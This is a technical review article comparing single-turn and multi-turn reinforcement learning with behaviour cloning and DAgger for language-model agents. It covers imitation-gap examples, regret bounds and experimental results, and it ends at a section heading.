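# Single-turn and multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models, and the limits of training on expert demonstrations

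## Training for one reply and training for a whole task

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further, mostly with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce examples of good behaviour written by people or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own behaviour, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For years, most RL on language models scored one reply at a time, and each episode ended after the model had answered a single prompt. Many of the tasks people now want models to do take more than one reply. A model that repairs a bug in a large codebase or shops on a phone has to act, look at what happened and act again, sometimes for dozens of steps, and one bad early step can ruin the rest.

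Researchers disagree about how to train for tasks like these. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a model to operate Android phones from screenshots. They write in their review of earlier work that optimising single turns from expert demonstrations "may result in sub-optimal strategies for multi-step problems", especially when the environment is random or keeps changing, as shopping sites do. They instead use RL over many turns, which learns from "sub-optimal, online interaction data", meaning the attempts the model makes during training, including its mistakes.

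The wording is cautious but a little odd, because it combines single-turn RL with learning from expert demonstrations. Single-turn RL of the kind it refers to, such as preference optimisation, mostly does not use expert demonstrations. Instead, the model writes candidate replies and raters compare them. Learning from demonstrations is usually plain supervised training. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), one of the three works the sentence cites, by an overlapping team, distinguished the two. It criticised short-sighted objectives that either copy successful demonstrations step by step or optimise preferences over single replies.

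It helps to split the claim into three choices that a developer can make separately. The first is whether training scores a reply on its own or by its effect on the whole task. The second is whether the actions come from an expert or from the model. The third is whether the developer fixes the data before training (offline) or has the model collect it during training (online).

These choices can be made independently. Ordinary preference training often has a short reach but uses the model's own replies, gathered online. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) kept a long reach and varied when the data was collected. It scored each reply by simulating the rest of the conversation, then trained some versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on conversations generated beforehand and others with the simulation running during training. With the same preference-learning method, the online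 version beat the offline one by a point or less on document editing, coding and mathematics, though a judge model rated it more interactive. The main comparison in *DigiRL*, by contrast, is between supervised training on fixed human demonstrations and online RL on the model's own attempts. The two methods differ in all three choices, so the comparison can't show which of them produced the gain from 17.7% to 67.2% of shopping tasks.

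### Bandits and decision processes

A *turn* is one complete output of the model, such as a message, a tool call or a tap on a screen, after which the user or the environment responds. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of turns and responses in one attempt at a task, and the *horizon* is the number of turns the task takes or allows. The *state* is everything the model has seen in the attempt before it chooses its next turn. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write it as the task prompt followed by every past action and observation. In practice, the model sometimes receives only part of this history, as in the phone agent of Bai and colleagues, which gets only the last two screenshots.

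The *policy*, π, is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability π(a|s) to each possible action a in each state s. The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory. In many agent tasks it is simply 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, with nothing in between. Three further quantities follow from it:

- Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from there on.
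- V(s), the value of the state, is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions that the policy would choose.
- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the *advantage*, or how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state.

All three depend on the policy. The value of a turn now depends on what the model will do in the situation it creates.

The RL literature calls the single-turn problem a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context, picks an action and, as *OLIVIA* (2026) defines it, receives a reward "for that action alone". For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is the reply, and the aim is to maximise the expected value of r(prompt, reply). The multi-turn problem is a Markov decision process, in which the action affects which state comes next and the aim is to maximise the expected return over the trajectory. For an agent, the next state is the old state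 followed by the action and whatever the environment sent back, as *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes for software engineering.

Formally, the bandit is a decision process with a horizon of one. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call preference training a "degenerate" decision process for this reason, and *Turn-PPO* (2025) recovers the single-turn setting by setting the number of turns to one. In practice, the two settings differ in when the reward arrives. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that single-turn methods assume a reward directly after each action, whereas a multi-turn environment may reveal the outcome only after a long exchange.

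A long conversation does not by itself make the problem multi-turn in this sense. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), separates static dialogue, where the transcript already exists and the model supplies only the next reply, from interactive tasks, where the next input depends on what the model said. A dataset of ten-turn conversations in which each reply is scored given a fixed history is still a collection of bandit problems with long prompts.

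Some multi-turn tasks can be trained one turn at a time. *COBALT* (2026) studies a model that writes a program, sees a failing test and tries again. It adopts an earlier argument that this task is "one-step recoverable", meaning that a bad program on one turn does not stop the model from writing a good one on the next. If so, the advantage of an action under the best policy equals its immediate reward minus the best immediate reward available, and choosing the action with the highest immediate reward at each turn is also best for the whole task. *COBALT* therefore trains each turn as a bandit problem. The importance of training for the whole task thus depends on how much one turn can help or harm later ones.

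### An ambiguous request

An invented example shows where the approaches differ. A user asks when the Springfield office opens, but the company has an office in each of two towns called Springfield, and the user is equally likely to mean either one. If the model answers immediately, it has to guess, and it succeeds 50% of the time. If it first asks which office the user means, it succeeds 95% of the time, with muddled replies and ordinary errors accounting for the other 5%.

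Suppose raters score single replies. The question contains no opening time, so they give it 0.2. The immediate answer gets 0.5 on average, because it is right half the time. If the model asks with probability p, its expected score is

0.5(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.5 − 0.3p,

which is highest at p = 0. Single-turn RL trains the model to answer at once, and does so without any failure of optimisation. Multi-turn RL uses the success of the whole exchange, which is

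0.5(1 − p) + 0.95p = 0.5 + 0.45p,

and this is highest at p = 1. The model learns to ask. The 0.95 does presuppose a model that uses the user's reply. For a model that asked and then guessed anyway, the question would be worth no more than 0.5.

Behaviour cloning, the RL literature's name for supervised training that reproduces a demonstrator's actions, also fails on this problem, but for a different reason. Suppose the demonstrator is an employee who already knows which office each user means, and so always answers immediately and correctly. The training data then pairs the same request with one office's hours half the time and the other's half the time, and never with a question. A model that fits this data perfectly gives each answer half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time, however much data the same employee provides.

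In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that annotators who see only the next reply prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a clarifying question, which leaves the query unanswered for now. To test the effect on training, they sampled several clarifying questions for each ambiguous query and trained models on pairs of these questions, changing only the preference labels. One set of labels came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The other came from simulating the user's reply and checking whether the model's next answer was right. On a 0–100 measure of overlap with the accepted answers, three base models scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 with the single-turn labels, and 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 with the labels from simulated replies. The single-turn labels left one of the models,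 Llama 3, slightly worse than before preference training.

That experiment is a clean test of reach, but every system in it always asks, so it only tests the choice of *which* question to ask. When Zhang and colleagues let a Llama 2 model choose between asking and answering, outcome labels raised how often it asked from about 12% of cases to about 56%, and its score from 21.3 to 24.3. Deciding when to ask therefore also improved results, but by less.

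The problem with the well-informed employee is called the imitation gap. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied agents in simulated worlds whose teachers could see things that the student could not. They proved that a student who imitates such a teacher perfectly ends up with the teacher's policy averaged over the hidden information. The result can be much worse than a guess between two offices. In their "poisoned doors" example, one door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the agent must find by trial and error. The other doors are unlocked; one gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which unlocked door is good and always takes it. With four doors in all, the student picks among the three unlocked ones at random and gets −2/3 on average, when working out the code would have given it 1. *A Bayesian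 Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to a lack of exploration in the demonstrations, since a teacher with privileged information has no reason to explore.

The example shows a problem with demonstrators who have no need to ask, not with demonstrations in general. A competent employee who knew no more than the model would have asked, and the clone would have learned to ask. *RAIL* (2026) reports the corresponding experiment on four small control tasks. When student and teacher had matching information, plain cloning and three other imitation methods matched or approached the teacher on every task.

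Real-world assistants do usually answer at once instead of asking for missing information. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed the stated purpose, or both the purpose and the details, from real user queries and counted how often models asked for what was missing. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in at most 11% of cases, and four open models in under 4%. After the team trained one of the open models, Qwen3.5-27B, it asked in 88% to 91% of cases, but on only 5% of queries that were complete to begin with. The training was entirely offline. A stronger model proposed questions, a simulated user replied, and the reward for each question depended on what it uncovered immediately and how well the dialogue could go afterwards.

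In the same experiment, plain supervised training on the best of those prepared dialogues already brought the model to between 82% and 86%, which fits poorly with the claim in DigiRL. A model trained to imitate demonstrations learns to ask questions when the demonstrations include them.

Multi-turn RL can also teach a model to ask clarifying questions, but rewarding only the final outcome is not always enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds two rewards, one for how much a question improves the chance of the right answer and one for asking when the query is ambiguous. When only the first was added, the model asked good questions but rarely, and when only the second was added, it asked more often but its questions were less useful.

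### One formula for four methods

All of these procedures raise the probability of certain actions in certain states. Li and colleagues, in their paper on DAgger, write them in a common form. Training chooses the policy π that maximises

E[ w(s,a) · log π(a|s) ],

where the states s and the actions a come from distributions that the developer chooses, and w(s,a) is a weight. For a reply of many tokens, log π(a|s) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. During an update the states, actions and weights count as fixed numbers, and only π moves. A positive weight pushes the probability of the action up, a negative one pushes it down, and a weight of zero drops the example. Most implementations add a penalty that keeps the model near an earlier version of itself.

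RL fits the form because the gradient of the expected return equals the average of A(s,a) times the gradient of log π(a|s), taken over states and actions that the current policy produces. Methods that follow this gradient are called policy-gradient RL.

| Method | Where states come from | Where actions come from | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert's trajectories | The expert | 1 |
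| Filtered behaviour cloning | Recorded trajectories, often the model's own | Whoever produced the trajectory | 1 if the trajectory succeeded, otherwise 0 |
| Policy-gradient RL | The current model's trajectories | The current model | The advantage |
| On-policy distillation | The current model's trajectories | The current model | Log-probability of the action under a stronger teacher, minus that under the model |

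The Springfield request can illustrate the table. Suppose a model at first responds to it with a question 10% of the time. Cloning the employee means training on demonstrations that contain no questions, with a weight of 1 on every answer, so the 10% falls toward zero.

Filtered behaviour cloning can train a model on its own successful attempts. Of every 1,000 attempts, 95 succeed after the model asks a question and 450 succeed by a lucky guess, so about 17% of the successes include a question. A model trained on these successes asks about 17% of the time. Each further round multiplies the odds of asking by 1.9, the success rate with a question (0.95) divided by the rate without one (0.5), and after seven rounds the model asks more than 90% of the time. The procedure looks like imitation, but it slowly does what one would want from RL because it selects attempts by their result at the end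 of the task.

Policy-gradient RL gets there more directly. The value of the opening state is 0.545, so asking has an advantage of +0.405 and answering has an advantage of −0.045. (GRPO, a widely used variant, estimates advantages by comparing several attempts at the same task.) If we replace the return with the raters' scores for single replies, the average score is 0.47, and the advantages become −0.27 for asking and +0.03 for answering. Training then favors answering over asking, even though the states, actions and algorithm are the same.

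In on-policy distillation, whether the student learns to ask depends on the teacher. A teacher that asks 90% of the time gives the question a weight of log(0.9/0.1), about +2.2. A teacher that can see which office the user means would hardly ever ask, so the weight would be strongly negative. The calculation includes no reward that could correct this.

A model can learn to ask questions from its own attempts only if it already asks them sometimes, a condition that the 10% figure obscures. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked on 1.6% of the queries whose purpose was unclear. At that rate, if the model attempted each of these queries eight times, it would ask a question on at most about one query in eight. The attempts at the other queries would contain nothing that could teach it to ask.

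Of the three choices in the claim, only the source of the actions has its own column. The reach of the objective is part of w, as the two sets of policy-gradient weights show. No column gives the time of collection, but it follows from whether the states and actions have to come from the *current* model. Policy-gradient RL and on-policy distillation need fresh attempts as the model changes, while cloning an expert does not, and filtered cloning works with or without them.

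The offline method of Zhang and colleagues takes its actions from a stronger model, as cloning does, but weights each by an exponential of its advantage, so that better questions count for more. A developer can also let the model act, then ask an expert what to do in each state it reached. This matters in long tasks because a cloned model's small errors can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers.

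## The case for training on expert demonstrations

Most openly developed agents learn to act by copying an expert, usually a stronger model rather than a person. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning on long teacher trajectories the dominant method for open software-engineering agents. The method is stable, takes little compute, and has better theoretical support than people often assume.

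### How developers clone an agent

A demonstration for an agent records thoughts, actions and observations in sequence. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describes a research agent, formats these as a conversation, with tool outputs in place of the user's messages. Training raises the probability of each recorded thought and action, given everything that came before it.

Only the tokens that the expert chose count toward the loss. Tool results and web pages stay in the model's input, but a mask sets their loss to zero. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model trained without the mask learns to make up tool results instead of waiting for them. The risk is serious because most tokens in agent data come from the environment.

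The learning signal is dense. Every token the expert wrote is a target, so one demonstration gives the model hundreds or thousands of small corrections. An RL attempt of the same length with a pass-or-fail reward at the end yields at most one bit of information. Cloning also needs no reward. It doesn't need exploration either, because demonstrations can contain actions the model would almost never try by itself.

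Training on expert demonstrations can produce large gains. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate 30,395 tool-use trajectories, all of which had passed an automatic check of the outcome. The model's scores rose on three tool-use benchmarks held out from training: from 52.4 to 85.1 on τ²-bench, from 30.4 to 60.6 on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, and from 16.9 to 52.8 on MCP-Atlas. A further round of preference training on the model's own decisions added only two to three and a half points to each score.

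In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent using only supervised fine-tuning. It fixed 49.5% of the real GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. SkyRL-Agent and DeepSWE, which other teams had trained with RL from the same base model, fixed 39.4% and 42.2% with the same context length. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method matches SkyRL-Agent's performance at one twenty-sixth of the cost. The comparison somewhat favors supervised fine-tuning, since the SERA agent learned from a 357-billion-parameter teacher that solves 60.8% of the same issues, and the RL agents had no teacher. A team with access to a much better model has good reason to copy it, but the result doesn't show which method would work better without one.

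### A guarantee that does not depend on length

The usual objection to behavior cloning is that errors compound. Older analyses found that the lost reward could grow with up to the square of the horizon when every turn earns a reward. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved a much better bound for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models already use.

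Suppose training picks from a class of N possible policies, and the class contains the expert's policy π\*. The expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. The return of any trajectory lies between 0 and R. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy and π̂ for the clone. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n.

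The left side is the *regret*, or how much worse the clone does than the expert. The right side does not include the horizon H. With 1,000 candidate policies, a reward of 1 for success and δ = 0.05, about 850 demonstrations bring the clone within 10 percentage points of the expert's success rate, whether the task takes five turns or 500.

The proof treats a whole trajectory as a single sample. The log-losses of its turns add up to minus the log-probability of all its actions, and the environment's own probabilities do not depend on the model. Minimising the loss therefore amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Standard theory then limits how far the clone's distribution over whole trajectories, P, can be from the expert's, Q. It does so in squared Hellinger distance,

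D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ. The distance is 0 if the distributions match and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. After n demonstrations it is at most about 2 log N / n. A demonstration of 500 turns counts as one sample, just as one of five turns does.

The last step converts this distance into lost reward. Let ρ be the probability that clone and expert disagree at least once during an attempt. The clone loses no reward on an attempt without a disagreement and at most R on an attempt with one, however badly it goes afterwards, so the regret is at most Rρ. The value of ρ is the same whether the clone or the expert is acting, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. The expert's own trajectories therefore determine ρ, and the proof doesn't need to analyze how the clone behaves in unfamiliar states. For a deterministic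 expert, ρ is at most 4D², so the regret is at most 4RD², which gives the bound.

Errors can still compound over a long task. A model that errs independently on 1% of turns will make at least one error in 63% of 100-turn tasks. But a longer demonstration gives the same weights more examples to learn from, so the error rate per turn can fall about as fast as the number of turns rises.

That argument depends on using the same parameters at every turn, as the table of bounds shows. The table omits constants, and N_h is the largest number of candidate policies at any one turn.

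| Reward | Same parameters at every turn | Separate parameters for each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at most R | R log N / n | H R log N_h / n |
| Up to 1 per turn, so R = H | H log N / n | H² log N_h / n |

A language model uses the same weights for every turn, and many agent tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. These tasks belong in the top left cell, the only one whose bound does not depend on H. The quadratic bound still applies in the bottom right cell.

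The result is weaker for language-model teachers, which usually sample their actions and so are not deterministic. The regret bound then shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the total reward has a fixed limit, the bound still doesn't grow with the horizon.

Foster and colleagues also asked whether an expert who answers questions during training would help. They constructed an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which each turn can earn a reward. In this environment, every imitation method has an expected regret of at least a constant times H/n, including methods that can ask the expert what to do in any state the learner reaches. This holds even though no single wrong action lowers the total reward by more than 1. Online imitation therefore doesn't always beat cloning when turns share parameters.

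Querying the expert during training can still work better than cloning in some cases. In one two-turn example, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a wrong first move is easy to correct on the next turn. A learner that can query the expert needs only a handful of attempts, while a model that only copies demonstrations has to learn the complicated first move. All of these results compare imitation methods with each other and do not cover RL, which learns from a reward and could outperform the expert.

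The experiments support the theorem best where the task doesn't change with length. Foster and colleagues cloned RL-trained experts in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider, where the player shoots enemies. They gave each clone the same network architecture as its expert and varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. After they rescaled the rewards so that the expert scored about 1, regret stayed roughly constant in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider as the horizon grew.

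Their language experiment is less favourable. A small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and with the same number of demonstrations, its regret rose as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy, which makes log N larger, and they show that the expert network's weights also grew with length. The result is consistent with the theorem, but it makes the theorem less reassuring for agent developers, because a 200-turn software task is usually more than a five-turn task repeated 40 times and so may need a more complex policy.

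### Why sampling from the model may add nothing

Another argument for staying with fixed data concerns RL from human preferences. The usual procedure fits a reward model to people's choices between replies, then uses RL to train the language model against it. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same choices. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions both approaches produce the same policy.

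In the proof, each reply τ gets a reward equal to log P(τ), its log-probability under some policy. RL with a bonus for randomness produces each reply with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. That exponential is P(τ), so RL returns the policy that defined the reward. If every reward model under consideration corresponds to a policy in this way, then fitting the best reward model and optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the best policy directly. The proof assumes perfect optimisation.

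Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrations, using SPIN, a method that adds the model's own samples to supervised fine-tuning as examples to avoid. In SPIN's linear form, the expected update is the same as in plain fine-tuning, because lowering the probability of all the model's samples with equal weight changes nothing on average.

Information theory also supports this conclusion. In this kind of RL, the language model samples new replies, and a reward model trained only on the original preferences scores them. Sampling and scoring therefore can't add information about what people want, though they can lose some.

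Yet online training works better than offline training in practice, as Swamy and colleagues confirmed in a controlled comparison. They trained models to summarise posts, using the same optimiser, starting model and human preferences for both methods. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and training used the best and worst. The online models' win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap hardly changed with the amount of preference data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that online training works better because extra samples make optimisation easier.

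Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a simple reward model can be learned from fewer examples than a good policy. RL then only has to search among the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas direct fitting searches among all policies. In support, a reward model much smaller than the summary-writing model picked out good summaries about as well as one that matched it in size.

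The explanation also implies that the advantage of online training should disappear where judging is as hard as writing. When Swamy and colleagues cut the summaries to two words, the online gain fell to about one percentage point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A judge has to know the reference to apply this measure, and anyone who knows the reference can just copy it. Online training brought no gain in this test.

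Both tests came out as predicted, but they involve one task and fairly small models, and a two-word summary may leave little room for any method to improve. If the explanation is right, it gives only limited support for cloning, because Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap on multi-turn and agentic tasks, where planning a solution is much harder than recognising one.

### What a responding environment changes

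The traditional reason for letting a learner act during training is that it can see its own mistakes and learn to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues remark that such recovery has no obvious role in text generation unless the model can somehow backtrack. When a model writes a single reply, each new state is the old text plus the token the model chose, so the result of each choice is predictable, and the model can't delete a bad sentence.

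By contrast, an agent operating a phone sees a screen produced by the phone, not by its own output, after a wrong tap. It can often press the back button, but only if it has learned to recognize a wrong screen. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that a cloned agent has seen only the expert's actions and never the results of other actions, which limits its ability to recover.

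The information argument weakens for the same reason. An error message, an unexpected page, or a test result showing whether the task succeeded is new evidence about the environment, and a reward model trained on old preferences contains none of it. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), argues for interaction on both grounds, because it exposes an agent to the states that its own small errors lead to, and because learning a reward model first gets more out of the same data.

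### What the guarantees assume

The theorem of Foster and colleagues needs a model class that contains the expert. Giving the clone the expert's architecture ensures this, but when a small model copies a large one, the class may not contain the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed that even if some policy in the class is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the expert, cloning may pick one whose distance is of order ε²H, where H is the number of turns. With ε² = 0.001 and 300 turns, that distance is of order 0.3. They also proved that the same growth can occur with any objective that sums a loss over steps, including those of standard online imitation methods, so asking the expert for more labels doesn't by itself remove the problem.

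The expert also has to be worth copying at every step. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert that takes a random action with probability η on each turn. To match the same expert without the noise, cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows roughly as (1 − η)^−H, where H is the number of turns. If an expert acts randomly on 5% of turns, only about 0.6% of its 100-turn demonstrations contain no random action. In the paper's tests on modular addition and school mathematics, models that learned from a noisy teacher's feedback on their own attempts did much better than models trained by cloning.

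Real demonstrations are noisy. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports repetition, malformed tool calls and calls to nonexistent tools, even in trajectories from strong models. It is less clear how much this noise currently hurts training. Shen and colleagues compared verified with completely unverified coding trajectories, in sets of up to 7,400, and found no benefit from verification. They suspect that a failed attempt can still teach a model how to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit.

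The guarantee also fails when the expert has information that the student lacks, which is the cause of the imitation gap. If the expert acts differently in two situations that look identical to the student, no policy available to the student can match the expert's. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes such a case in robotics.

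Developers can introduce such gaps when they build their data. For some trajectories in *Davinci-Tool*, the demonstrator worked from a guide extracted from an earlier successful run, and Yuan and colleagues removed the guide from the training examples. The benchmark gains suggest that this did no great harm, but a student trained on such data could learn to act on knowledge it doesn't have. *From Patches to Trajectories* uses the known bug fix to select good steps and blocks steps that rely on leaked information. A developer can also restrict what the demonstrator sees. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) argues that how well a clone handles new tasks depends on the information available to the expert as well as the number of demonstrations.

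The theorem gives little practical help in deciding how many demonstrations are enough. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests estimating the logarithm of a class's size from the number of parameters, at most 32 bits each. By that estimate, the bound of Foster and colleagues for a 30-billion-parameter model would fall below 1 only after more than five trillion demonstrations, but Yuan and colleagues got their gains from about 30,000. This crude estimate ignores everything the model knew before fine-tuning, so the theorem is better evidence about how a task's length matters than about how much data a real agent needs.

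Finally, the guarantee measures how closely the model matches the expert, but a user may accept any correct answer. A mathematics problem, for example, can have many correct solutions. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail when the rule for correct answers is simple but the expert's choice among them is not. Suppose one possible rule accepts only answer A, another accepts both A and B, and every demonstration gives A. Both rules fit the data. A maximum-likelihood learner that allows every policy consistent with either rule may then answer B to a new question, even if only A is correct. Joshi and colleagues also give a different learning method that still uses only fixed demonstrations. The amount of data it needs depends on the number of possible reward rules, not on how the expert chooses among correct answers, although the result covers only single-turn problems.

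Copying an expert also gives a model no general way to surpass that expert. Shen and colleagues trained a student model on 8,000 trajectories from the Django codebase. It solved 52.2% of Django issues, while its teacher solved 51.2%, a difference within the noise. They say that a student's performance is largely limited by its teacher's, and that RL may be the only way to further improve the strongest models, which have no better teacher to copy.

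## The case for expert corrections on the model's own attempts

A cloned model reaches states that differ from those in its training data, a mismatch researchers call *covariate shift*. One remedy is to have the expert correct the model in the states it reaches on its own attempts.

### How small errors compound

The standard argument for expert corrections on the model's own attempts comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. That assumption fails for a policy, because its actions affect its later inputs.

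Suppose a task has H turns and each turn can earn up to 1 unit of reward. In the states that the expert visits, the clone picks a wrong action on a fraction e of turns. Until its first error, the clone is on a path the expert could have taken, so e describes it well. After that error it could be anywhere, and in the worst case it earns nothing more. The chance of a first error on any given turn is at most the error rate for that turn, and these rates add up to He over the task. Each first error costs at most H units, so

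J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ H · He = eH².

With e = 0.01 and H = 50, the bound allows a loss of 25 of the 50 reward units. If errors are equally likely on every turn, about 60% of runs contain no error (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and the expected loss is about 11 units even when the first error ruins everything after it. The loss reaches 25 units when the same average error rate falls entirely on the first turn, so that the clone fails immediately in half of its runs. If an error took away only the reward of its own turn, the expected loss would be 0.5 units.

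*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes problems where losses do grow with the square of the sequence length. In one, a model predicts a sequence, and each output becomes the input for the next. The model errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output, which would average half an error in 50 outputs. When it has to rely on its own previous outputs, the expected number of errors is 9.4.

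### Mistakes that an expert could undo

The quadratic bound assumes that one error can spoil the rest of the task. Often it doesn't. *Recoverability*, written μ, is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

μ = max [ Q\*(s, π\*(s)) − Q\*(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over all states s and actions a, and Q\* is the expected return when the expert acts from the next turn onwards. If a wrong tap on a phone wastes that turn and one more to press the back button, μ is 2. If an agent can send money to the wrong person with no way to get it back, μ may be as large as H.

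To get a bound from μ, imagine that the learner acts for the first t turns and the expert finishes the task. Compare this with a run in which the expert takes over one turn earlier. The two runs differ in who takes one action, which costs at most μ, and only if the learner disagrees with the expert there. Adding up these differences over all H turns gives

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ μHe.

With H = 50 and e = 0.01, the loss is at most 1 unit instead of 25 when μ = 2, but the upper bound is 25 again when μ = 50.

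However, e here is the error rate in the states the learner reaches, whereas in the quadratic bound it is the error rate in the expert's states, which cloning reduces directly. A clone that errs on 1% of turns in familiar states may do much worse in unfamiliar ones. To make its error rate small in the states it reaches, the learner needs the expert's answers in those states.

### DAgger and AggreVaTe

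Ross and Bagnell's paper had already proposed two methods that gradually hand control from the expert to the learner. The method that became standard is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", from the paper by Ross and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on those trajectories.
2. The current policy attempts the task. With probability β, the expert may take a turn instead, which keeps a weak early policy from spending its time in states that a better one would never reach.
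3. The expert gives the action it would take in every state visited, whoever acted there.
4. The developer adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on everything.
5. After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The guarantee holds only if the average of β over the rounds approaches zero. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often worked best. They tested the method on handwriting recognition, a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

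After roughly μH rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the policies loses at most μHe plus a constant, where e is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states the procedure collected. A student too small to imitate the expert across all those states will still have a high e, however many rounds it trains for.

In AggreVaTe, a later method by Ross and Bagnell, the expert instead provides the value of an action, meaning how well the task would go if the learner took that action and the expert then finished. This lets the learner distinguish a harmless deviation from a disastrous one. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-turn task where a learner with this feedback needs far less data than one that sees only the expert's actions. Adding the same values to fixed demonstrations doesn't help in this task, so the benefit depends on letting the learner act.

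### Why the two theories disagree

The quadratic bound is correct, and so is the result of Foster and colleagues that the regret of cloning need not grow with the horizon. The older argument takes the error rate e as given, while the newer one is about how low the error rate gets after n demonstrations. Four assumptions account for the difference between the two results.

| Assumption | Effect on the bound | Does it hold for language-model agents? |
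|---|---|---|
| Training uses the logarithmic loss | Longer demonstrations can lower the error rate per turn | Yes |
| All turns share the same parameters | One turn's data helps with the others | Yes |
| The total reward has a fixed limit | One error can't cost more as the task gets longer | Usually, if the task is scored as pass or fail |
| The model can represent the expert | More demonstrations can drive the error towards zero | Doubtful for a small model copying a large one |

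The error guarantee depends on the loss function. If training only counts wrong actions, the guaranteed error rate per turn after n demonstrations is about log N / n, where N is the number of candidate policies. Longer demonstrations don't improve this guarantee, because turns within a trajectory depend on each other, so 500 turns are not 500 independent examples. Foster and colleagues note that this limit is tight even with two candidate policies.

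Capping the total reward at 1 removes another factor of H. If a task is worth 1 unit for success and nothing for failure, a clone with an independent 1% chance of error on each of 50 turns has about a 40% chance of making any error, so its expected loss is at most about 0.4 units. The earlier example allowed a loss of 25 units only because it offered 50.

Corrections have their clearest theoretical advantage when each turn has separate parameters. Foster and colleagues' bound for DAgger is then about μ log N / n, compared with R log N / n for cloning, where R is the largest possible total reward. With shared parameters, the DAgger bound becomes μH log N / n, which is better than the cloning bound only if μ is much smaller than R/H. Even with separate parameters, corrections help only if mistakes are recoverable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves a lower bound that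 grows as H² and still applies when the learner can query the expert in the states it visits.

If the student can't represent the expert, its error rate has a floor that extra demonstrations cannot lower. If that floor is 1% per turn, e no longer shrinks as tasks get longer, and the older argument becomes relevant again. For cloning with a loss that counts wrong actions, Foster and colleagues give a bound that multiplies this floor by RH, the maximum total reward times the number of turns. Over 50 turns, a student with a 1% floor could therefore lose about half the available reward, even with unlimited data.

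Corrections don't remove the floor, but in a recoverable task they can make each error less harmful. This is compatible with the proof by Rohatgi and colleagues that online imitation also suffers from such a mismatch, because they measure how far the student's whole trajectories are from the expert's. By that measure, a student that takes a wrong turn and recovers still counts as different from the expert, even though a user who only wants the task done may not mind.

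### DAgger with a language model as the expert

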